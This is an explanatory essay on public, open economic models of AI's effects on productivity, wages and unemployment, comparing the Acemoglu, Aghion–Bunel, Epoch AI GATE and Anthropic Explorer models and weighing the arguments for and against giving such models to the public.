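# Open economic models as a public tool for deciding about AI

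## Open economic models and what they are meant to improve

An economic model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about an economy into numbers such as output, wages or unemployment. In the past two years, several organisations have published online models of how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the economy. Visitors enter guesses about how capable AI will become and how widely firms will use it, and see the economic results the model calculates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs *What will our economic future look like?* The Stone Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, and the research group Epoch AI has a similar model.

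The builders describe their aims modestly. The MIT centre made its page "to let you be part of the discussion", and Anthropic presents its own as a tool for thinking. These aims imply a testable claim that people who use such a model will reason better about AI than they would have without it. Testing it requires some idea of how a model works, how much of its workings outsiders can see, and what would count as better reasoning.

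### One calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu built a very small model to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so a rise of 1% means the same workers and machines produce 1% more. The model appears in Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 before it was published in a journal.

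The estimate is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, justifies this calculation. Under the theorem, if one part of an economy becomes a little cheaper to run, total productivity rises by roughly that saving multiplied by the part's weight in the economy.

In an economy that produces $100, Acemoglu put the tasks that AI could in principle take over or speed up at $20. Firms would find AI worth paying for on only 23% of those tasks within the decade, which leaves $4.60. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the saving is 14.4% of $4.60, or 66 cents. After ten years the economy is 0.66% more productive than it would otherwise have been, a gain of less than 0.07% a year.

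Each of the four percentages is a parameter, a number that someone enters into the model. In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) kept the formula but used different numbers. They put the affected tasks at 60% of the economy, relying on a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require, whereas Acemoglu's source assessed individual tasks. They raised the share of those tasks worth automating from 23% to 50%, because the lower figure came from research on computer vision at the prices of the time and computing gets about 22% cheaper each year. At that pace, half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. They also raised the labour saving from 27% to 40% by counting an experiment on programmers that Acemoglu had set aside because its task was too narrow. Their result is 6.8%.

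| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The last column is a small sensitivity analysis in which one parameter changes at a time, to show which has the most effect on the result. No single change raises Acemoglu's figure above 2%. The tenfold gap appears because the differences multiply, and nearly half of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the first row. Two economists can therefore agree on the formula, each defend four reasonable-looking values, and get results that differ by a factor of ten. Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula across the range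 of values they found in the literature and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

All of these are early estimates, and AI has improved a great deal since. Acemoglu granted in Fortune (2024) that generative AI might make tremendous progress within a few years and do "much more than the 4.6% I currently estimate", though he thought it unlikely. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that really large gains would take something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. Moll and Imas (2026), by contrast, argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They still expect growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years, well short of 10%.

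The 27% cost saving has held up better than the 4.6% it is multiplied by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain at 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies, and 27% falls inside both ranges. The 4.6% is far more doubtful. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model behind Anthropic's page. The closest equivalent to the 4.6% in that model is the share of all work that AI performs, which the paper sets at 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the case.

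### Scenarios, forecasts and baselines

Korinek and colleagues call those three cases modest, substantial and extreme change, and "attach no probabilities to them". Each is a scenario, meaning the outcome that follows from a stated set of assumptions. The substantial case uses a multiplication similar to Acemoglu's. Multiplying labour's 60% share of income by the 30% of tasks that AI affects, the 40% of occasions on which people use it for those tasks, and a gain of 0.45 on each occasion gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Output rises by more than that, 8.3%, mainly because automated work draws in extra capital.

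A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will have raised productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035. This forecast can turn out to be wrong in a way that a scenario cannot, because a scenario is not a claim that its assumptions will hold. Epoch AI calls its model's output "conditional forecasts" and warns that they are not its own view of the future, so for a reader they are in effect scenarios. The difference matters because numbers are easily repeated without their labels. Someone who hears that AI could bring growth of 15% a year by 2030, as in the extreme case, cannot tell from the number alone whether anybody expects it.

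Both kinds of statement also depend on a baseline, the path the economy would follow if nothing changed. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI the American economy would grow by 2% a year, reaching about $33.5 trillion in 2030. Their 8.3% is a gain over that figure, not over the size of the economy today. Acemoglu's 0.66% is likewise a gain over a baseline.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are hard to check because nobody observes the baseline, meaning what the economy would have done without AI. American productivity growth has picked up recently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI, and that AI's contribution has been small so far. An economist who thought those older factors were weaker could credit AI with more, using the same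 statistics. So even Arnon's 1.5% will have no official figure to be compared with in 2035 until someone estimates the baseline.

### Degrees of openness

A fully open model has code, data and assumptions that outsiders can inspect, run and change. Many models called open meet only part of this definition, so what a person can do with them depends on how open they are.

If a modeller publishes only results, the reader can only believe them or not. Documentation (the equations, the parameters and where each came from) lets the reader dispute the reasoning. It is practically all a reader needs for a formula as short as Acemoglu's, since anyone with a pocket calculator can reproduce the 0.66%, but it isn't enough for a model with dozens of equations. An interactive page lets people without any training change the parameters, but only those that the builder chose to make adjustable, and each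 starts at a default, the value the model uses unless the user changes it. With the code, an outsider can run the model and find mistakes that the documentation doesn't show. With the data, the outsider can also check whether the parameters follow from the evidence. The last degree of openness is a licence that gives others the legal right to alter the model and publish their own version.

Real models do not follow these steps in order. Arnon's projection comes with its formula and a downloadable file of AI exposure for 784 occupations. Anthropic has an interactive page and a technical report with the full system of equations, but the page does not mention any code. Epoch AI offers a paper, a "playground" with adjustable settings and a description of each parameter. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, publishes a great deal of data and sometimes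 its code, as its director Swagel explains in *the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*. But it also relies on tax and other records that it must legally keep confidential.

Users are most likely to be misled by the difference between turning a dial and changing an equation. Suppose a user thinks AI will mainly speed up research, bringing better technology to every industry sooner. The MIT page has no dial for that, because Acemoglu's formula covers only the production of goods and services. Korinek and colleagues include research, but in a form that adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case, and they describe that estimate as probably a lower bound. More than one economist who reviewed a draft told Anthropic that it might be underestimating this effect. A user who shares that objection cannot express it by turning the dials,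 even to their maximum, and would have to change the equations.

Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects may come from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected expert forecasts and found that these beliefs accounted for most of the spread, while different beliefs about how fast AI would progress accounted for less. If so, a page that mostly asks its visitors how fast AI will improve would focus on the smaller source of disagreement.

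### Who uses a model, and how to tell whether it helped

Citizens, legislators and outside analysts want different things from a model. A citizen has perhaps ten minutes and no model of their own, so only an interactive page is of direct use to them. On Anthropic's page, a visitor answers five questions, about what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes them and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs, and can compare the answers with those of 10,980 American adults. Legislators and their staff usually start from a draft bill and want to know what it would do. The current AI pages serve them badly. Anthropic's leaves out policy responses, so they cannot enter a retraining programme or a tax on computing power. Outside analysts, in universities, think tanks or rival agencies, are the ones who can use code and data, and the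 other two groups depend on them to find errors.

For any of these users, "better reasoning" has to be defined as something observable before anyone can check it. One sign is that a user can predict what a dial will do before touching it, which shows that they understand the mechanism. A good trick question for the Korinek model is what happens to productivity if AI does more of its tasks alone and fewer alongside a worker, with the same saving on each. To a first approximation, productivity stays the same, because only the size of the saving matters, but wages for the automated tasks become income for the owners of capital. A user who gets this right has learned how the model works, which is useful, although the economy may not work the same way.

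Another sign is that people who disagree find the assumption they disagree about. Arnon puts 40% of the economy within AI's reach and Acemoglu 20%, although both drew on the same research, by Eloundou and colleagues, which sorts tasks into five bands according to how much of each task AI could do. The middle band covers tasks of which AI could do 50–90%, but Eloundou and colleagues also gave it a score of 0.5 for convenience. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu read the score as "AI can do 50% of this task", applied a rule that only tasks above 50% count, and dropped the whole band. Arnon went back to the original definition and kept it. Most of the twofold difference therefore comes from how each of them read one label. That is easy to resolve once found, but finding it took published documentation, because comparing the totals would not have revealed it.

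Open models are also meant to help people revise their beliefs when evidence comes in. Model builders sometimes do this in public. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. It later measured how often Claude fails at the tasks people give it and, as The Decoder reported, cut the estimate roughly in half. Among ordinary users, a change of mind proves little by itself, because someone who arrives with their own guess and leaves repeating the default on the screen may have learned nothing. A fair test of whether users learn from evidence needs evidence that clearly points one way, and for AI that is scarce. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the small effects that the Federal Reserve economists found in 2026 fit the modest scenario and the early months of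 the extreme one about equally well.

The last sign is a changed bill, which matters most to legislators but is also the easiest to misread. People's policy preferences differ for reasons that no model of output will settle. Karger and colleagues, for example, found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also backs a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A bill may also change because its sponsor lost a vote, and a model's number may enter the debate only afterwards. An observer should therefore check whether the draft was compared with an estimate and then changed at the point the estimate concerned. A sponsor who trims a programme because its estimated cost was higher than expected has used the estimate, whereas one who searches for a model that supports the existing draft has not, though both will cite a number in debate.

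## Arguments for and against giving models to the public

In the lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds computer simulations, argued that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, but an unwritten one whose assumptions no one can check. Someone who says AI will bring mass unemployment has likewise guessed how much work AI can do, how fast firms will adopt it and how long a laid-off clerk takes to find another job. The case for open models is that these guesses are better written down where other people can examine them.

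### The case for openness

When assumptions are written down, a reader can see how much of a conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from the analyst. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Manski (2011) summarizes research as assumptions + data = conclusions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but fewer people will find them believable. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

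Manski and Daniel Nagin showed how this works with records of young offenders in Utah. They asked whether confining offenders in residential facilities made them more or less likely to reoffend. With no assumption about how judges chose sentences, the records supported only weak conclusions. If judges pick whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the records suggest that confining everyone would lead to more reoffending than confining no one. If judges confine only the offenders they think most dangerous, the same records suggest the opposite, so a reader who saw only one of these results would think the data had settled the question.

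Open models should also end the monopoly on estimates held by whoever produces them. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office told the Speaker of the House that the pending health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its twenty-five-page letter gave no range for the figure and did not explain the method, and the New York Times reported the number as fact. Three days later Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, wrote in the same newspaper that the legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion. Readers now had two exact numbers, $700 billion apart, and could not find the assumptions that explained the difference. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". The rival estimate broke the office's monopoly but did little to help anyone reason about the legislation, because the public could not run either calculation.

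Recent experience in banking gives some support to the claim that outsiders improve models. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates what large banks would lose in an imagined severe recession and uses the result to help set how much capital each must hold. Trade groups for the banks sued in December 2024 to make the process more open. When the Fed proposed publishing its models in 2025, the groups said that "all interested parties" could now suggest improvements (Finadium, *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*). Two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). This is evidence that outsiders influenced the framework, which is weaker than evidence that they found and fixed errors in the models. The banks being tested also had the strongest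 reason to study the models, and the closest readers of a public AI model may likewise have a stake in its results.

Lastly, a shared model gives opponents something in common to argue over. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that citizens owe one another reasons that others can examine, and an open model is one way to lay them out. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996), which restates an argument from the book *Trust in Numbers*, describes an example from American dam building. From 1936 the law required the Army Corps of Engineers to show that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Railroads and electricity companies, which disliked competing with public canals and dams, sent people to Congress to attack the Corps's freight forecasts and interest rates. They seldom won, but they made the Corps spell out its methods. Disputes went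 worse where there was no common method. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on California's Kings River, but each measured the benefits in its own way, and they fought in public for more than a decade.

Finding the assumption behind a disagreement doesn't automatically resolve it, though. In the 1990s the research organisation RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% would cost $34 million through treatment or $783 million through action in the countries that produce the drug. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of achieving the same cut through interdiction near the source at a few tens of millions, and said RAND had failed to account for major costs that interdiction imposes on traffickers. The White House drug policy director had already cited RAND in Congress to argue for treatment, and the chairman of a House subcommittee later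 cited the rival study to argue for interdiction. A review committee that Manski chaired found neither study a sound basis for policy. The two sides knew which assumption divided them, but the data were too weak to settle it, as they are in much of the argument about AI.

### The objections, with replies

**Publishing a model doesn't ensure that people can use or understand it.** The standard example is OpenFisca, a calculator of taxes and benefits whose code a French government agency released in 2011. Society in Silico's *The Open Source Revolution*, an account by people sympathetic to a later rival, PolicyEngine, describes several problems. Using OpenFisca took programming skill that most citizens and many researchers lacked. It contained the rules but no sample of households, so a user could work out one family's benefits but not the cost of a reform. Governments were wary of unofficial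 figures that might contradict their own, and citizens couldn't judge between competing estimates. Tax law also changes constantly, and nobody was responsible for keeping the code up to date.

The account promotes a product, but its list is plausible, and an interactive page solves only the programming problem. The stronger reply is that the public can benefit from open models without checking them personally. Porter notes that few shareholders can read a company's audited accounts, but experts can learn something from them. The benefit to citizens therefore depends on whether competent people examine the models and whether the public hears about it.

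**A model narrows the questions.** The most influential statement of this objection is *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto that Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) published in *Nature* a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, disclose the interests and values behind a model, consider the effects of publishing a number, and admit what they don't know. Their example of framing is a shoreline erosion model that the Army Corps used to justify spending on beaches. The model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well restoration works, and it was easy to manipulate in favour of building. In the pandemic, employment and civil liberties mattered alongside deaths, but modellers could not simply turn them into numbers and add them up.

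The public economic models of AI have the same limits. A visitor to Anthropic's page may worry most about who will control the most powerful systems, or whether a job done alongside AI will still be worth having, but the page has no inputs for either concern.

Arguments made in words can narrow a question too, however. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked their committee a yes-or-no question, whether greenhouse gas emissions endanger Americans. The committee answered yes, mostly without numbers, and didn't discuss what cutting emissions would cost. Five scientists sceptical of the mainstream view wrote the other report for the Department of Energy and stressed the cost of aggressive policy. In Manski's view, neither report properly compared costs and benefits, which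 is what a climate-economy model is for. Leaving out the model therefore doesn't remove the framing, and can make what is missing harder to notice. This reply doesn't help with things that nobody can measure, and the manifesto is right that a model's builders should say plainly what they left out.

**People trust numbers more than the evidence warrants.** Some results are stated more exactly than the evidence allows. Manski calls this "incredible certitude", and the term covers both the budget office's $138 billion and Holtz-Eakin's $562 billion. Analysts have reasons to give a single figure. In a story that Manski admits may be apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Readers also trust numbers for the wrong reasons. Porter argues that numbers gained their power in American public life because people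 distrusted officials and experts, and a calculation done by rule seemed to leave no room for anybody's judgement. If so, people can trust a number even when it is inaccurate.

A model's estimate can easily look more exact than it is. Saltelli and colleagues cite the estimate that Britain would have 510,000 COVID-19 deaths if it did nothing. The modellers' own test, which varied a single parameter, gave 410,000 to 550,000, and varying more would probably have widened the range. In their manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues therefore ask modellers to vary all uncertain inputs at once. Similarly, most of the gap between Acemoglu's productivity estimate and Aghion and Bunel's appears only when several inputs change together. A visitor who changes one input at a time on a public page will therefore tend to think the answer is more certain than it is.

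Manski proposes publishing a low score and a high score for each bill, as British government departments must do for the costs and benefits of legislation they send to Parliament. Former officials in Washington told Manski that Congress would dislike this, and experiments can test whether ordinary readers understand a range. A range also doesn't settle how a legislator should vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retraining programme costs $10 billion and brings benefits of $2 billion if AI changes little, or $30 billion if it changes a lot. Passing it could lose $8 billion, and rejecting it could mean missing a gain of $20 billion. A legislator who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should vote for the programme, while one who wants the best worst case should vote against it, since doing nothing never loses money. Manski treats both rules as reasonable and says that decision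 theory cannot choose between them. The range still helps, because it shows that the vote depends on attitudes to risk as well as on facts about AI.

It is hard to predict whether opening models to the public would make people more or less likely to trust them too much. Visible settings might remind people that somebody chose the numbers, but they might also make a guess look scientific, especially one the user entered.

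**People game published rules.** Porter gives the example of tax, where accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write more rules to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new rules. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that when the Fed proposed to publish the models it uses to test banks, critics feared this would invite gamesmanship. A bank that knows which loans have low projected losses in the model can hold more of them without becoming any safer. The Fed finalised the reform on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that it would weaken the tests and the banks' resilience, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

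Porter also offers a reply. The alternative to published rules is to let officials decide case by case, and they might even decide better, but the public would soon suspect them of abusing their power. How much gaming matters depends on how the number is used. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted in the same Chinese report, wants supervisors to use the tests to look for weaknesses and stop using them to set capital requirements, which would leave banks with less to gain from gaming them. Nobody's taxes or funding yet depend on the figure on Anthropic's or Epoch AI's page, so there is little reason to game it. That would change if a legislature tied money to an economic model of AI, for instance by paying workers when estimated job losses passed some threshold.

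People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model built on how they behaved under past rules may be wrong under a new one. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it famous in 1976. For example, visitors to Anthropic's page can set how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. If Congress made unemployment benefits more generous, some people might search for longer and others might retrain for better work. A legislator who used the old value to assess that change would get the wrong answer.

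The usual answer is a structural model, which uses people's goals and constraints to predict how they would respond to a new rule. It still needs parameters, and analysts often treat their best estimates as if they were true. *Structural models for policy-making*, a 2021 paper on uncertain parameters, recommends keeping every set of values that the data cannot reject and judging policies across all of them. This is sound advice, but the data can so far reject very little about the larger effects of AI. An open model at least lets a sceptic enter a different response and see how much it matters, though it can't show which response to expect.

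### What each argument predicts

Several of these disputes are about facts. If openness helps, it should have observable effects on what users know, who finds mistakes and what legislators cite, and each objection implies other effects. Researchers can test the predictions about users now, using the existing AI pages. The predictions about monopoly, gaming and changing behaviour can be tested only on models that have already shaped public decisions, so that evidence has to come from budgets, banking and climate policy.

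| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models state their assumptions | Users can name the assumption their conclusion depends on most, more often than readers of a written report can | Users remember only the headline number |
| Openness ends a monopoly | Legislators and journalists cite outside estimates, and the official body sometimes revises its own in response | Outside estimates exist and nobody uses them |
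| Outsiders find errors | People outside the organisation report mistakes that its staff missed, and the builders fix them | Nearly all corrections come from the builders |
| Opponents get a common object | Disputes shrink to a few named parameters | Each side picks its own values and goes on quarrelling about totals |
| Access is not understanding | Most visitors leave the defaults alone and cannot predict what a dial will do | Untrained visitors predict it correctly after a short session |
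| A model narrows the questions | After using one, people give less weight to concerns it leaves out | Those concerns keep their place in users' reasoning |
| Numbers carry unearned authority | People trust an exact figure more than an honest range, and repeat it without its conditions | People use the range and trust its source as much as before |
| People game published rules | After publication, those affected move towards whatever the model rewards, with no real improvement | Their behaviour changes no more than it did under secret rules |
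| Behaviour shifts with policy | Projections miss by more after a large change in policy than in quiet years | The errors are about the same size in both |

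## How the public models of AI and the economy work

Two public models go well beyond the multiplication that Acemoglu used. Epoch AI's GATE models investment in AI and the growth that pays for more of it. Anthropic's Econ Scenario Explorer models the workers whose jobs AI takes over and the time they need to find new ones. GATE covers the world economy up to the point where AI can do every task, while the Explorer covers the United States and stops in 2030. Entering much the same beliefs in both can produce very different answers, mostly because their equations differ.

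### How GATE turns investment into growth

Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025. It is an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to another system, here AI development, and each affects the other. Investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The paper, *GATE* (2025), describes this loop in three modules.

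The compute module calculates how much computing power investment produces. Investors can buy more chips or fund research into better chips or better algorithms. The module combines these into effective compute, which is the number of calculations the world's AI chips can do multiplied by how much more each calculation achieves as algorithms improve. Better algorithms improve the chips already installed as well as new ones, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. With Epoch AI's defaults, the number of calculations a dollar buys initially grows by 27.5% a year, and algorithms initially improve by 70% a year.

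Under the model's default settings, chips cost more when the stock expands quickly. Buying chips equal to half the existing stock within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and buying as many as already exist costs ten times as much as normal. The model also caps total algorithmic improvement at 10,000-fold, a number that Epoch AI describes as highly speculative, with a plausible range from 100-fold to a trillion-fold.

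The automation module converts computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do. The largest training run in early 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Letting a trained model think for longer counts as extra training compute, up to a factor of about 300. AI starts with about 10% of tasks. Its share begins to rise at around 3 × 10³⁰ calculations and reaches 100% at around 3 × 10³⁶, with each tenfold increase in between adding roughly 15 percentage points. The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ plausible and lists this number among the few that affect the results most.

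Computing power also determines how many "digital workers" the economy has, meaning how many people would be needed to do the same work. Doing a year of one person's work takes 10¹⁵ calculations on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest, a billion times more.

The production module combines people, AI and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

output = (effective labour)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35

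Effective labour is a kind of average over all tasks that gives most weight to the scarcest ones. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. When it is low, the slowest task holds back the rest. GATE's default is about 0.61. Epoch AI calculates that, at a slightly higher value, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks would raise effective labour to at most 2.25 times its original level, because people would still have to do the other two thirds.

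In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest, aiming to give a typical household the best possible lifetime of consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold and that AI will eventually do every task. The best plan is therefore to invest enormous sums early, because bringing full automation forward by a year is worth tens of trillions of dollars.

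### The 23% growth path

With its default settings, GATE projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's builders, report this figure in the newsletter article *AI and explosive growth redux* and call it "extremely unlikely". The growth results from the model's planner investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of everything the world produces. Epoch AI estimated that the major AI firms actually spent about $200 billion in 2024.

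GATE's default path depends on $25 trillion of investment in 2025 that never took place, so actual growth in 2027 will be a weak test of the model's equations. Measurements from 2026 also put the world well short of that path. In the default runs, growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks in the American economy, and that people used it about a tenth of the times those tasks came up, which amounts to 1.4% of all work.

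The model's builders added three optional settings to lower the growth it predicts. The first makes research less profitable for those who fund it, because competitors copy the results. The second makes investors unsure how much AI will ever be able to do, and the third stops displaced workers from ever moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, Potlogea and Ho still got 12% growth when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and more than 30% around full automation. They conclude that it is hard to understand why some economists confidently rule out such growth.

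That conclusion depends heavily on assumptions that none of the three settings changes. One is that enough computing power can do any task, including physical work, without robots. Another is that AI workers can multiply far faster than people. Economists who doubt explosive growth usually doubt one of these assumptions. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge most of this, and they cannot fully explain why GATE's investment figures are so far above real ones. They do not believe those figures, but they still treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

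Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reported growth of 2 to 20 times the historical rate during automation but advised against treating the results as precise predictions. The documentation also warns that the computer finds the planner's best choices by repeated approximation, which works badly for some combinations of settings. If a user changes a setting and sees a strange jump, the cause may therefore be an error in the calculation rather than a fact about AI. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study the general shape of events, such as heavy investment arriving before the growth it produces.

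### How the Explorer turns AI into wages and unemployment

Anthropic released version 1.0 of the Explorer in September 2026. The user states how much work AI will do by 2030, and the equations give the effect on output, pay and jobs. The model does not include a planner or computing power.

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy more finely than Epoch AI does in GATE, into individual instances of a task, such as reviewing one contract. A worker or a piece of capital does each one, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks replace one another even less easily than in GATE. Published estimates are both above and below 1, so the choice of 0.5 is a judgement. In the model, AI can do tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4% of American workers.

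A scenario specifies how five quantities change over time: the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use it on those tasks, how much it raises productivity with each use, how much of the work it does alone, and how many new tasks for people appear for each task it takes over. The web page has a question about job searches instead of new tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
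| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
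| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shows how the equations fit together. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work and does three quarters of that without people, so it automates 9% of all work. New tasks replace a quarter of the work people lose, so 6.75% of the wage bill goes to the owners of capital instead. The tasks people keep become more expensive relative to the automated ones, and the economy spends more on them because it cannot easily do without them, so workers regain about 2%. They lose about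 1.5% because demand for capital pushes up its price. The net loss is a little over 6% of the labour share, which falls from 60% to about 56.3%. Solving the equations exactly gives 56.1%.

In the extreme scenario, the same forces leave workers' total income almost exactly where it would have been without AI, because their share of the economy is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. Income from capital is 81% higher.

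Whether AI assists people or works alone greatly affects GDP and wages, even if it saves the same amount either way. Suppose AI does 12% of all work, with the savings assumed in the substantial scenario, and everyone who loses a job finds another at once. If AI only assists people, the paper's closed-form solution (a set of formulas short enough for a spreadsheet) puts GDP 4.6% and wages 4.1% above the no-AI path. If AI always works alone, GDP is 10.3% above that path but wages are only 0.8% above it. Autonomous AI draws in much more capital, which raises output, and the owners of that capital collect most of the gain.

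Unemployment comes from two delays. When demand for office work drops, pay there falls slowly, closing half the gap to its new level each year, and in the meantime firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Those people then have trouble moving to other kinds of work. In normal times, Korinek and colleagues count an unemployed manager's application for a job as an electrician or a nurse as 17% as effective as one from a person with that background. They derived this figure from government survey records in which about one job-finder in seven moved between office work and other work. They cut it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

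The 8% has some support. Managers and professionals cross over less often than sales and office staff, and a figure fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 9%. The 4% is an assumption about a situation nobody has seen, in which a large part of the office workforce looks for other work at the same time.

Two other numbers stay the same in all three scenarios, so comparing the scenarios does not show how much the results depend on them. One is how readily the supply of capital grows when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, and average pay in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7% above the no-AI path. If it were 1, average pay would end up 9.2% below that path. The other is how quickly wages adjust. If they adjusted at once, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take a 42% pay cut and almost all of them would have jobs. If wages adjusted very slowly,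 these workers' pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI and 24% of them would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for the speed of adjustment, so the extreme scenario's 17.9% unemployment among cognitive workers is much less certain than it looks in the table.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

The survey behind the Explorer ran in August 2026 on polling firm Morning Consult's online panel. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine business emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. The other four questions covered the same topics as those on the web page.

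Korinek and colleagues turned each answer into a parameter. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. They multiplied that three quarters by 95%, because some office work will always happen in person, and by the 62% of work that is cognitive, which means AI could do 44% of the economy's work. The other medians were use on 40% of the tasks AI can do, a time saving of about a third, slightly less than half of the work done by AI alone, and a job search of about eight months. Opinions varied widely. About 30% of respondents thought AI saved no time even on a task that suits it, and 49% thought it cut the time at least in half.

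The step from eight tasks to 44% of the economy is the weakest in the calculation. The survey also asked employed people what share of their own working hours goes to tasks AI will do as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27%, but the grid of eight tasks implied 71%. Korinek and colleagues note the mismatch and use the grid. Using 27% instead, with everything else the same, lowers the GDP gain in the closed-form solution from about 11% to about 4%. The finding that the public expects something close to the substantial scenario therefore depends on which of two reasonable questions the researchers chose.

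The web page and the paper give slightly different results for the typical respondent. Anthropic's page gives a GDP gain of 10% and unemployment of around 5%, while the paper's table has 8.6% and 4.6%. Neither explains the difference, but it most likely comes from the order of the steps. For the table, the researchers ran each person's answers through the model separately and took the median result. The page seems to give the result for an imaginary person who gave the median answer to every question. Putting those median answers through the closed-form solution gives a GDP gain of 10.8% before any unemployment, and some unemployment would lower that to around 10%. The paper's introduction describes this second method, although its table uses the first.

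The two methods give different results because the model multiplies the answers together. Suppose three people answer two questions with 1 and 5, 3 and 1, and 5 and 3. The median answer to each question is 3, so multiplying the medians gives 9. Multiplying each person's answers first gives 5, 3 and 15, and the median of those is 5.

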